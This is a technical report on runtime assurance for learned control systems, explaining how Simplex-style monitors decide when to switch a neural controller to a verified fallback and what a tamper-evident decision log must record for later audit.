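# Verifiable logging of runtime assurance switching decisions in learned control systems

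## Switched controllers and the purpose of their records

Runtime assurance is an architecture for control systems in which a monitor supervises an unverified controller during operation and can replace its output with that of a verified one. The unverified controller, now often a neural network, drives the vehicle, aircraft or robot most of the time. The verified controller, or fallback, is a much simpler program that may do nothing except brake. It takes over when the monitor can no longer show that the fallback could still keep the system safe. In every control period, usually a small fraction of a second, the monitor decides whether to leave control where it is, switch to the fallback, or return control to the unverified controller. Verifiable logging records these switching decisions so that an outsider can detect later changes to the record and check whether each decision was right.

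### Why a neural network runs under a monitor

Engineers usually cannot verify the network on its own. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at a probability of 10⁻⁹, or roughly one in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). Testing alone will not show that a neural autopilot meets that standard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that autonomous control may need hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Formally verifying sophisticated controllers at design time is also typically intractable, according to Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*.

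Runtime assurance shifts the burden of proof from the network to two smaller parts, the fallback and the monitor. If both are correct, the system stays safe whatever the network proposes, and nobody has to repeat the proof after retraining the network. The guarantee depends on verifying these parts, but Maderbacher and colleagues complain that much of the literature simply assumes a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. The 2021 tutorial also warns that having a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

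The supervised controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a monitor with a single prepared maneuver, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A neural network can take the pilot's place because the monitor does not depend on how the supervised controller works internally.

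### One control period

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, explain the check with a ground rover whose fallback applies the maximum deceleration $a_{max}$. From speed $v$ it needs a distance of

$$d_{br}(v) = \frac{v^2}{2\,a_{max}}$$

to stop. The safe set, meaning the states that satisfy the safety requirement, contains every state in which the rover has not hit anything. The recoverable set is smaller. It contains only the states in which the braking distance is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle, so that the fallback would stop in time if it took over now. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is still in the safe set, but it has left the recoverable set.

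Suppose a vehicle is 12 m from an obstacle and moving towards it at 10 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its control period is 0.1 s. At the start of the period, the system computes a state estimate (distance and speed) from its sensors. The learned controller receives the estimate and proposes an action, such as accelerating at 2 m/s². The monitor checks only whether the vehicle could still stop in time after that action. It computes that at the end of the period the vehicle would be 10.99 m from the obstacle and moving at 10.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 10.40 m, which is less than the remaining distance, so the learned controller acts.

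A tenth of a second later, the learned controller proposes the same acceleration. The vehicle would end the period 9.96 m away at 10.4 m/s, but it would need 10.82 m to stop. The monitor discards the proposal and switches to the fallback, which starts from 10.99 m and 10.2 m/s and stops the vehicle with 0.59 m to spare. The monitor has to check one period ahead because a monitor that switched only after the vehicle had left the recoverable set would call the fallback too late.

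These calculations treat distance and speed as exact. A real monitor has to allow for measurement error and disturbances, so it may compute a reachable set (all the states the system could occupy by then) and test whether the whole set is recoverable. It must also finish in time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) reports that decisions for a path-tracking robot took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, the latter under a tenth of the control period. The method achieves this by doing the computationally heavy analysis at design time.

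### From factory upgrades to neural controllers

The two-controller pattern is called the Simplex architecture, and it was first developed for factories where people were afraid to change working software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), a report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes a plant that never adopted a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify its control code had brought the process down. The standard protection, several computers that vote, doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the other two outvote it. If they upgrade two, those two outvote the third even when the new version has a bug.

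Their alternative was to let the redundant controllers disagree, provided that each satisfies the same requirements, and to keep a trusted "safety unit" that can take over. They demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, and invited the audience to rewrite its control software, even if they introduced bugs. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the idea to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha published the general principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) interprets it as a technique for combining any two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

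Neural networks were used early in this work, but to choose between controllers rather than to control the system. Ferreira and Krogh, in *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Network Estimates of Stability Regions*, trained networks to estimate in which states each of several conventional controllers would be stable, and based the switching rule on those estimates. The learned part was therefore in the monitor, which is the part one now wants to verify.

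Phan and colleagues put the network in the driving position and used the switch to improve it. While the fallback controls the plant, their network keeps running in shadow: it still proposes an action in every period, a simulation works out where that action would have led, and a training algorithm penalizes the network if the answer is an unrecoverable state. The penalty turned out to matter a good deal. On an inverted pendulum they compared it with the obvious alternative, which is to substitute the fallback's action and train on that. Networks from the substitution method went on to produce unrecoverable actions in all of the test runs, from 1,000 random starting states. The penalized networks produced none. (For record-keeping this has an awkward consequence: the network that proposed an action on Monday may have different weights by Tuesday.)

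Recent work still builds on the Simplex architecture. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the cooperation between the trusted and learned sides from control to perception. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simplex as the runtime layer for machines that contain large general-purpose models.

### Switching, filtering and latching

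A switch passes on one controller's output or the other's. A filter modifies the proposed action, and typically solves a small optimization problem to do so:

$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u_{des} - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety constraints}$$

where $u_{des}$ is the action that the learned controller wants and $u_{act}$ the one that reaches the actuators. In the second period of the braking example, a filter with the same one-period test would have turned the proposed +2 m/s² into about −2.1 m/s², less than half of full braking.

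Filtering is gentler than switching, and Hobbs and colleagues say that filters produce smooth output while switches chatter, that is, jump back and forth. Jäger and colleagues say that filters chatter. The two claims are probably compatible, because the first concerns how the computed action varies with the state, and the second concerns what happens when small fluctuations near the boundary keep turning a constraint on and off. A switch is easier to audit because a yes-or-no test determines which of two options it chooses, while checking a filter requires establishing that its output was the closest permissible action.

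Switches differ in how they return control to the learned controller. An unlatched switch returns it as soon as the check passes again. If the learned controller in the example keeps commanding 2 m/s², an unlatched switch returns control to it after thirteen periods of braking, at 3.7 m/s, and takes control away again in the next period. A latched switch keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS holds its maneuver until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, while other systems keep the fallback in control until a human resets them.

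Phan and colleagues write the rule with a memory. With $m_t$ for the controller in charge at time $t$, either $L$ (learned) or $F$ (fallback), it reads

$$m_t = \begin{cases} F & \text{if } m_{t-1}=L \text{ and the proposal is unrecoverable} \\ L & \text{if } m_{t-1}=F \text{ and the release condition holds} \\ m_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before returning control to the network, they either simulate it in charge for a number of steps and require that no new takeover would occur, or require a minimum distance from the switching boundary. Because the decision also depends on $m_{t-1}$, the same distance, speed and proposal can correctly lead to different decisions, so judging a latched decision requires knowing which controller was acting before as well as the sensor values.

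They also overstate the history when they say that the fallback in the traditional architecture keeps control forever once it takes over. Ferreira and Krogh describe a Simplex configuration with three controllers, in which the safety controller brings the system back to its normal operating region and the reliable everyday controller then resumes. There seems to have been no established way, however, to return control to the experimental controller.

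### Who needs the record, and who might change it

Hobbs and colleagues list generalized requirements for Auto GCAS, one of which is that the system record data about each activation of the recovery maneuver. Engineers can use these data to judge whether the monitor interferes too often, which matters because one pilot in the Auto GCAS research thought that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. But a log of activations cannot reveal missed detections, in which the monitor should have taken control and did not, because they leave no entry. Finding them also requires a record of the periods without activations.

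Other readers come later and trust less. An accident investigator wants to know which controller was acting in the last seconds and whether the fallback still had a chance when it took over. A regulator may ask whether the monitors in a whole fleet behave as the manufacturer claimed when it sought approval. In court, and at the insurer's, the question becomes whose fault it was: that of the company that built the monitor, say, or of an owner who let the brakes wear until 5 m/s² was no longer true. (Which of these people may demand the data is a matter of law and varies by sector.)

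The record is normally stored on equipment controlled by someone with a stake in what it shows. The owner of the worn brakes would be better off if the log showed a late takeover. The manufacturer has more to lose, since a fault in the monitor is a fault in every vehicle it has sold. An intruder who has interfered with the controller wants to leave no trace. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) credits the Stuxnet worm with ending the belief that industrial control systems were invulnerable to software attack, and redesigns Simplex for security. Even the three-computer prototype from 1995 could withstand an attacker with full administrator rights on one of its computers. Such defenses protect the plant, but they do not by themselves protect a log file that the same attacker can open and edit.

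### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Suppose the vehicle from the example did hit the obstacle. The record of the second period contains a distance of 10.99 m, a speed of 10.2 m/s and a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s². It also shows that the learned controller was in charge before and that the fallback took over. An investigator must establish four things.

- The record is unaltered. These are the values that the monitor wrote at the time, and nobody has since changed, for instance, "learned controller continues" into "fallback takes over".
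- The record is complete. Every control period has its entry. Someone can leave each surviving entry untouched and still delete the half second that matters, or stop the logging before it.
- The decision follows from the recorded inputs. With these numbers the rule does demand the fallback. Had the entry ended in "learned controller continues", it could be perfectly genuine and the monitor defective.
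- The inputs were true. If the sensor measured 10.99 m and the real distance was 8.99 m, the monitor applied its rule correctly to a false number, and the vehicle struck the obstacle at about 3.8 m/s under full braking.

Proving that a record is unaltered does not prove that the decision was right or the sensor accurate, although people often assume it does. Cryptography can help detect alteration and, with some outside assistance, missing entries. Testing the decision requires running the check again on the recorded values. Judging whether those values were accurate depends on the sensors and on whatever independent evidence of the scene survives.

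The cryptographic part uses hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one digit of a record changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find two records with the same string. The holder of a secret key computes a digital signature from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key was used to sign exactly those data. Neither tool is enough alone, because a person who edits a record can also recompute a hash stored beside it, and a manufacturer who holds the signing key can sign a second version of events.

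Such a log is called tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof because no log on a machine in the owner's garage can be made impossible to change. The owner can always destroy the memory chip. However, someone who kept an earlier hash of a tamper-evident log in a place the owner cannot reach can detect changes to it.

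## How the containment check decides who is in control

In the braking example, the monitor checked whether the fallback could still stop the vehicle if it took over one control period later. Defining this check exactly, while accounting for measurement errors and disturbances, requires three sets of states.

### The sets and the rule

Let $x$ be the state of the system (for the vehicle, its distance and speed) and $\mathcal{S}$ the safe set. The reachable set contains every state the system could occupy during a period of length $\Delta$ if it starts anywhere in a set $\hat X$, the controller applies the action $u$, and the disturbances $w$ stay within known bounds $W$:

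$$\mathrm{Reach}(\hat X,u,\Delta)=\{\,\psi(x_0,u,w,t) : x_0\in\hat X,\ w\in W,\ 0\le t\le\Delta\,\}$$

Here $\psi$ is the solution of the equations of motion, and $\hat X$ holds all the states compatible with the latest measurement. With $F$ for the fallback controller, the recoverable set is

$$\mathcal{R}=\{\,x : \mathrm{Reach}(\{x\},F,\infty)\subseteq\mathcal{S}\,\}$$

In period $k$ the learned controller may keep control only if its proposed action $u_k$ passes the containment check

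$$\mathrm{Reach}(\hat X_k,u_k,\Delta)\subseteq\mathcal{R}$$

A short induction proves that this keeps the system safe. Suppose the true state is in $\mathcal{R}$ at the start of a period. If the check passes, the state is still in $\mathcal{R}$ at the end. If it fails, the fallback acts from a state in $\mathcal{R}$ and, by the definition of that set, never leaves it. The proof needs the true state to be in $\mathcal{R}$, but other states in $\hat X_k$ may lie outside it. The proof also needs $\hat X_k$ to contain the true state, and a corrupted sensor can violate that condition.

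Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of safe states recoverable if the fallback never leads out of it. The union of all such sets is also recoverable, so it is the largest one, the $\mathcal{R}$ above. An engineer need not know $\mathcal{R}$ exactly, because a smaller recoverable set that is easier to compute gives the same guarantee. The only drawback is that the fallback sometimes takes over unnecessarily.

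Using $\mathcal{S}$ in place of $\mathcal{R}$ breaks the guarantee, and *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes this as a common error in applied work. The paper also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the learned controller, since otherwise it could not undo that controller's actions.

### The check on a braking vehicle

A faster version of the vehicle from the previous section measures a distance of 30 m and a speed of 15 m/s, with errors of up to 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s. The network's proposed command is to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one period of 0.1 s. The fallback brakes at $b = 5$ m/s².

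The useful quantity is the margin, the distance that would remain after full braking:

$$M(d,v)=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A state is recoverable when its margin is positive. While the vehicle accelerates at $a$, the margin changes at the rate

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=-v\left(1+\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

The margin keeps shrinking under any action short of full braking, so the monitor only has to test the end of the period. It can also start from a single worst case, the shortest possible distance with the highest possible speed. Under full braking, $a=-b$ and the margin stays constant, so the vehicle stops with a gap equal to the margin it had when the fallback took over.

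The worst case here is a distance of 29.5 m and a speed of 15.2 m/s. During the period, the vehicle covers 1.53 m and reaches 15.4 m/s. It then needs 23.72 m to stop and has 27.97 m left, a margin of +4.25 m, so the learned controller keeps control.

At a later reading of 25.5 m, again at 15 m/s, the network makes the same proposal. The result is now negative:

| Measured distance | Starting state in the check | Margin after the proposed action | Decision |
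|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 29.5 m, 15.2 m/s (worst case) | +4.25 m | learned controller continues |
| 25.5 m | 25.0 m, 15.2 m/s (worst case) | −0.25 m | fallback takes over |
| 25.5 m | 25.5 m, 15.0 m/s (point estimate) | +0.89 m | learned controller would continue |

The fallback takes over at once. In the worst case, the vehicle is then 25.0 m from the obstacle and moving at 15.2 m/s, and it stops with 1.90 m to spare. A monitor that used only the point estimate would have accepted the action. If the true state had been the worst case, braking would then have started one period too late, and the vehicle would have hit the obstacle at about 1.6 m/s. The same sensor readings can therefore lead to opposite decisions, and judging either decision requires the error bounds that the monitor used.

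### SOTER's longer look-ahead

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, generate the monitor automatically from a declaration of the two controllers and the safety requirement. Their rule ignores the proposed action altogether. With $m$ again for the controller in charge, $s_t$ for the current state and $*$ for any controller whatever, it reads

$$m \leftarrow \begin{cases} L & \text{if } m=F \text{ and } s_t\in\varphi_{safer}\\ F & \text{if } m=L \text{ and } \mathrm{Reach}(s_t,*,2\Delta)\not\subseteq\varphi_{safe}\\ m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

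The monitor runs once every $\Delta$ but checks $2\Delta$ ahead. If it leaves the learned controller in charge, it cannot switch control until $\Delta$ has passed, and the fallback, which runs on its own clock, may take up to another $\Delta$ to act. In the drone example, the monitor runs every 150 ms, so the look-ahead is 300 ms.

Although $\varphi_{safe}$ is called the safe set, the proof requires it to be what this report calls a recoverable set: from any starting state in $\varphi_{safe}$, the fallback must keep the system inside it forever. Someone who programs $\varphi_{safe}$ as "no collision yet", without this condition, gets a monitor that compiles but does not protect the system.

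For the vehicle, SOTER's rule is more cautious than the one-period check on the network's actual proposal. If the motor can accelerate it at no more than 2 m/s², then at 15 m/s SOTER's rule calls the fallback once the measured distance falls below 27.9 m, while the one-period check does so only below 25.7 m. The rule switches 2.2 m earlier, but it allows for anything the network could have proposed, so an auditor can re-check the decision from the state, the mode and the motor's limits without knowing the actual proposal.

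Desai and colleagues return control to the learned controller only when the state is in the stricter set $\varphi_{safer}$, from which no controller can leave $\varphi_{safe}$ within $2\Delta$. If a programmer makes $\varphi_{safer}$ as large as this condition allows, the test for returning control is exactly the reverse of the test for taking it away. A vehicle that loses its learned controller at 27.9 m would then get it back after a single period of braking, and probably lose it again soon after. The programmer chooses both $\varphi_{safer}$ and $\Delta$. A long $\Delta$ makes the system conservative, and a short one combined with a large $\varphi_{safer}$ makes it switch more often.

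The claim that $\Delta$ is short enough also needs a proof. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) formalizes this requirement as the adequacy of the sampling time and shows how to generate such proofs automatically.

### Computing reachable sets while driving

The vehicle has a formula for its margin, but most systems don't, so a program must compute their reachable sets numerically. Engineers traditionally did this at design time because it took too long to do while the system was running. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), the journal version of a conference paper by Stanley Bak, Taylor Johnson and colleagues, moved part of the computation into the control loop. On an inverted pendulum with limited actuation, combining design-time and run-time computation more than doubled the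 verifiable region compared with the earlier approach. The run-time computation ran on ARM processors and even on Atmel AVR microcontrollers.

The algorithm divides the time horizon into steps and covers the reachable states with boxes. The boxes always contain every reachable state, so if none of them touches an obstacle, no collision is possible within the horizon under the model. But they also contain states that the system cannot reach, so an overlap may be a false alarm. The algorithm therefore halves the time step and repeats the computation with smaller boxes, as often as its time limit allows.

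Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, tested this with four learned controllers on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. In each 50 ms period, the monitor assumed that the proposed steering and throttle would stay fixed for a full second, computed the boxes, and switched to a gap-following fallback if any box touched a cone or a wall. It returned control to the learned controller only after 25 consecutive periods of safe behavior.

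On the car's embedded computer, the check took about 5 ms on average with a 10 ms budget and 9 to 11 ms with a 25 ms budget. It overran the smaller budget in under 2% of periods and the larger in under 0.1%. These are averages on ordinary Linux, and the team did not derive a worst-case execution time. In one configuration with the 25 ms budget, the longest observed computations averaged about 32 ms.

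The safety results are harder to interpret. The real car had no collisions in 80 runs, but its track had no obstacles, and the learned controllers were in control only 9 to 26% of the time. That share was low largely because the laboratory track is narrow, and a car that holds its steering fixed for a full second there nearly always hits a wall. In 1,440 simulations, some with cones and some without, the car collided 93 times.

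Those collisions are consistent with the reachability algorithm. The monitor tested whether the boxes touched an obstacle, which is containment in the safe set, and nobody had verified the fallback. The one-second horizon partly compensates for this, because the team based it on the car's stopping time. A car that could hold its course for a second without hitting anything can usually brake on the same course, but their fallback steers toward gaps. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that their car can enter states where a crash is unavoidable. More than half of the collisions occurred at the highest speed with two of the controllers, and a longer horizon eliminated those collisions.

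Two features of the method complicate logging. To save memory, the program discards each box after checking it, so the evidence is gone by the end of the period unless the monitor saves some of it. The number of refinements also depends on how busy the processor was, so the same inputs can produce a takeover on a loaded computer and none on an idle one. An auditor would need the final step size and, after a takeover, the box that touched the obstacle.

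### Why the monitor leaves the network out

Holding the action fixed for a second is crude, because a real controller would react as the wall came closer. Musau and colleagues would prefer to compute reachable sets with the network in the loop, but they point out that this requires a model of the sensors. To predict what a camera-based network will do half a second from now, the monitor must predict the image the camera will capture.

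Even without cameras, the analysis still requires a specialist. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes this year's friendly competition for tools that verify systems with neural controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, which were unchanged from last year. One benchmark is an adaptive cruise control that resembles the running example. The lead car starts between 79 and 100 m ahead, both speeds are known to within a range of 0.2 m/s, and the lead car suddenly slows down. The tool has to show that the following car keeps a safe distance for 5 s, or 50 control periods.

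The network in this benchmark has five layers of 20 neurons, while the camera network on the racing car had about 1.6 million parameters. Verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with network size in the worst case. The tools use approximations and hardware acceleration to reduce it. CROWN-Reach splits the set of starting states and processes the pieces in parallel on graphics processors. Another entrant, immrax, does not yet support controllers that sample at intervals, so it analyzes each benchmark as if the network reacted continuously. The organizers ran all the tools in containers on a common server, not in a control loop. For now, a runtime monitor is better off treating the network's output as a given number, as in the braking example, or allowing for every possible output, as SOTER does.

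### Stored plans in place of a verified fallback

The approaches so far rely on a verified fallback. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes an alternative that verifies one plan at a time. In every period, the monitor simulates a sequence of future inputs and stores it if it leads back to a region where a backup controller works. If the main controller later fails, the system follows the stored sequence and then switches permanently to the backup.

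*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows the backup controller to be unverified too. Each period has the same steps.

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The backup controller builds a complete plan that begins with this action.
3. The monitor simulates the plan, or computes reachable sets if there are disturbances, and accepts it only if the system stays safe forever when it repeats the last command.
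4. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. If the monitor rejects it, the old plan stays.
5. The system executes the first command of the stored plan and deletes it.

At 30 m, the vehicle's plan is to accelerate for one period, brake for 31, then stand still. The monitor finds a worst-case gap of 4.25 m at the end and accepts the plan. At 25.5 m, the corresponding plan would end 0.25 m beyond the obstacle. The monitor rejects it and executes the next command of the last accepted plan, which is to brake.

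The proof of safety is again by induction. The system begins with a permanently safe plan, and the monitor only replaces one such plan with another. A bad backup controller can make the system overly conservative but not unsafe. The same is true of a slow one, because a computation that exceeds its time limit counts as a rejection. In one case study, neural networks flying groups of F-16s in simulation caused a collision without this architecture. With it, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while keeping 1,500 feet apart.

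The method assumes an accurate model of the system and a plan that is safe forever. For a car, that plan can be to stop. Airplanes can't stop, so the suggested plan for a group of them is to fly in circles that don't intersect. Miller and colleagues list the method as safe only if all safe states are recoverable. That seems too strict, because the theorem requires plans that remain safe forever and so doesn't need this condition. The caveat does apply to an implementation that simulates a plan for only a few seconds.

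Of these methods, this one leaves the most convenient evidence. The accepted plan is a short list of commands, which anyone with the model can simulate again without knowing how either controller works. This makes the plan close to a containment certificate. But a rejection can be understood only alongside the previously stored plan, and the record must show whether the new plan failed the check or the check ran out of time.

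### Value functions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does the heavy work in advance and leaves a function to look up. For every state, the value function $V(x)$ gives the smallest clearance the system would ever have if the controller did its best and the disturbances did their worst. Let $\ell(x)$ be the present clearance, positive in the safe set. Then $V$ solves

$$\min\left\{\ell(x)-V,\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\min_{w}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,w)\right\}=0$$

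where $f$ contains the equations of motion. A program solves this backwards in time from $V=\ell$. Once the solution stops changing, the states with $V(x)\ge 0$ are those from which the best possible controller can keep the system safe.

For the braking vehicle, $V$ is already known to be the margin $M$. Substituting $M$ into the second term gives $-v(1+u/b)$, which reaches its maximum of zero at full braking, as the equation requires. In other cases, the boundary has to be computed. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) traces it for an emergency-braking task by simulating maximum braking from a dense grid of distances and speeds, and uses the result to evaluate a learned boundary.

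A value-function filter allows the proposed action if $V$ stays positive at the states that action leads to. Otherwise it substitutes the action that raises $V$ fastest, or reduces it least. So the function defines both the switching rule and the fallback. The drawback is the size of the grid that stores $V$. With 100 points per dimension, the vehicle's two dimensions need 10,000 entries, and a system with six would need a trillion.

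*SCRAMPPI* (2026) uses such a function to ensure that a planner always has a contingency maneuver available. The planner samples many action sequences, accepts those that keep such a maneuver feasible, and averages them. The average may not be acceptable even if each sequence is, since averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right can lead into the obstacle. The program therefore simulates the first averaged action for one step and repeats the check. If this fails, it tries the first action of the best-scoring accepted sequence. If that also fails, it reports the failure to a separate switching logic, which starts the recovery only if the task's trigger rule covers this kind of failure.

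A failed check and a takeover are therefore separate events in such a system, and each needs its own entry in the log. The log also needs the value of $V$ at the tested state and the exact version of the table it came from, because an auditor can learn very little from a value whose table is unidentified.

### Unsafe rules and cautious ones

Miller and colleagues object to the usual switching rules on two opposing grounds, using three-state systems as examples. In one of these, the fallback keeps the system in its initial state forever, while the learned controller moves it to a middle state that is still safe. From the middle state, both controllers lead to the unsafe state. A monitor that checks only whether the next state is safe will allow the move, and the system will become unsafe one step later. Looking further ahead doesn't solve this, because one can always add more safe states between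 the middle state and the unsafe one.

This objection is fatal to rules based on the safe set, but it does not apply to the check against $\mathcal{R}$, which Miller and colleagues prove safe. They criticize that check for blocking the learned controller when it would have done no harm. To show this, they change one arrow in the diagram so that the learned controller returns from the middle state to the initial one. It could now alternate between the two states forever without harm, but the monitor never lets it act because the fallback still cannot recover from the middle state. The braking vehicle has the same problem if the network can steer. The network may be about to drive around the obstacle, but the monitor only checks whether the fallback could brake in time.

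They propose to learn the switching rule instead. A reinforcement-learning algorithm earns a reward for every step in which the untrusted controller acts, and a penalty for entering an unsafe state of

$$p=-\frac{r_{max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

where $r_{max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $n$ the number of states. The penalty is so large that no sequence of rewards can make up for it. In the experiments, with the maximum length of an episode in place of $n$, it comes to about −1,500 in the longer scenarios, against a reward of 1 per step. The learned rule often increased the use of the untrusted controller by more than 50% in simulations of cars and aircraft, and it caused no violations in the reported scenarios. The reachability-based rule still did better in two of the five scenarios.

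The comparison somewhat favors the learned rule. The recoverable set was difficult to compute, so in four of the five scenarios the competing monitors used the safe set, which the paper had already shown to be unsound. The theorem guarantees safety for an optimal switching rule, but standard training produces a network with half a million parameters or more that tests well and has not been proven optimal. Such a monitor would also be awkward to audit. An auditor could rerun the network to confirm that it made the recorded decision, but would have no containment check to examine.

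Adding fallbacks is a more conservative remedy. Jäger and colleagues give the monitor several, and the learned controller keeps control as long as the monitor can certify the proposed action with any one of them. The monitor tries the fallback with the fastest recovery first. It would let a vehicle with one fallback that brakes and another that swerves get closer to the obstacle than a vehicle that can only brake. The record then has to identify the fallback that passed.

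### From a boundary to a deadline

A monitor can also reduce unnecessary takeovers by checking how much time is left for recovery. Many monitors react as soon as the state leaves a trigger set that lies well inside $\mathcal{R}$, when recovery will remain possible for a while. The monitor could instead let the learned controller continue until the last moment at which the fallback would still work.

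In the braking example, this deadline follows from how fast the margin shrinks. At 30 m, in the worst case and with constant acceleration at 2 m/s², the fallback must start within 0.29 s. At 25.5 m it must start within 0.089 s, which is less than one control period, so the monitor must start the fallback immediately.

*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) turns this into a general rule. The scheduler calls the fallback when a safety certificate will continue to hold for no more than one sampling interval. The rule requires the switch to be instantaneous, and it requires engineers to prove in advance that the fallback works from every state in which the scheduler might call it. An actuator that took 50 ms to respond would use up more than half of the 0.089 s in the example.

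*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) optimizes the time of handover. For each candidate time, the method predicts where the recovery controller would bring the system within a fixed duration, then scores how recoverable the system is, how much better off it would be than under the current controller, and how abrupt the handover would be. A feasibility condition on the tube of predicted states restricts the choice. This could improve performance for robots near their physical limits, but the monitor depends on its model being accurate for longer than one period.

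SCRAMPPI sets the time allowed for recovery when the recovery begins and counts down from there. If each control update restarted the countdown, the system could keep postponing the deadline and never reach safety. The monitor therefore has to remember when the recovery began, and a later check of any decision made during the recovery needs that time as well as the state at the moment of the decision.

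## What a decision record must contain

One test settles most questions about what belongs in a decision record: could a stranger with the record and an archive of the software reach the same decision as the monitor? For control period $k$, the monitor is a function

$$(m_k,\ r_k,\ z_k)=G_\theta(\hat X_k,\ u_k,\ m_{k-1},\ z_{k-1},\ n_k)$$

The monitor's program $G$ takes as inputs the set of possible states $\hat X_k$, the proposed action $u_k$, the controller already in charge $m_{k-1}$, any other memory stored from earlier periods $z_{k-1}$ (such as a plan or a countdown), and the amount of computation it had time for, $n_k$. It returns the controller for this period, a reason, and an updated memory. $\theta$ stands for the monitor's settings, the vehicle model and the recoverable set. The record must contain each input and everything in $\theta$, or identify each item exactly enough for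 a reader to fetch it from the archive.

That is enough to repeat the decision. To connect the decision to the physical world, the record also needs the command that the system actually sent to the actuator and a hash of the raw sensor data behind the state estimate.

### Order, time and precision

Each record needs a clock time and a sequence number that rises by one every control period. Clocks jump when they are corrected, and people make mistakes with them. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder. In its sample log, a halt command and a run command eight records apart have the same time to the millisecond. This is presumably a typing error, but an investigator with only the times could not tell which command came first.

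Their draft does include two clock times, the robot's and the recorder's, in case the two disagree. A record of a switching decision must also distinguish the time of the measurement from the time of the check. Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, built a black box for hospital transport robots that keeps each message's own timestamp and adds a local one only if the message has none. The two timestamps can differ by the time the message took to arrive. In the braking example, the worst-case margin at 25.5 m was −0.25 m, and the vehicle covers 0.25 m in about 16 ms. Unless the error bounds already allow for the delay, a reading that is 16 ms older than the auditor assumes can reverse the result.

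The record must also store numbers at the precision the monitor used. Suppose the sensors measure 25.80 m and 15.04 m/s, with the same error bounds and the same proposal as before. The worst-case margin is −0.07 m, so the fallback takes over. If the logging software rounds the speed to 15.0 m/s, an auditor will calculate a margin of +0.05 m and wrongly conclude that the monitor should not have switched.

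### The proposal and the software behind it

The record must contain the proposed action itself, because rerunning the same version of the network on the stored input doesn't always reproduce the output. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that schedules drones and is configured to always choose the most probable next token. The same prompt, processed in two batches with different neighboring prompts, produced outputs that matched for 1,573 tokens and then diverged, because batching can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers.

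If the record includes the action, an auditor can usually repeat the check without running the network. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) assumes that the next state depends on the current state and the action, not on which controller chose the action. For example, a file system responds to "delete" in the same way whoever issues the command. For this to hold, the record must include every argument that affects the result, such as the path of the file to delete or the rate and duration of a vehicle's acceleration. The record should also include the network's version, so that engineers can investigate why it proposed an unsafe action, such as accelerating towards an obstacle.

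The exception is a monitor that contains a neural network. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), a neural network computes the safety certificate, and a verifier checks during operation whether the certificate is valid throughout a predicted region. To repeat the check, an auditor needs the certificate network's exact weights, the predicted region and the verifier's settings.

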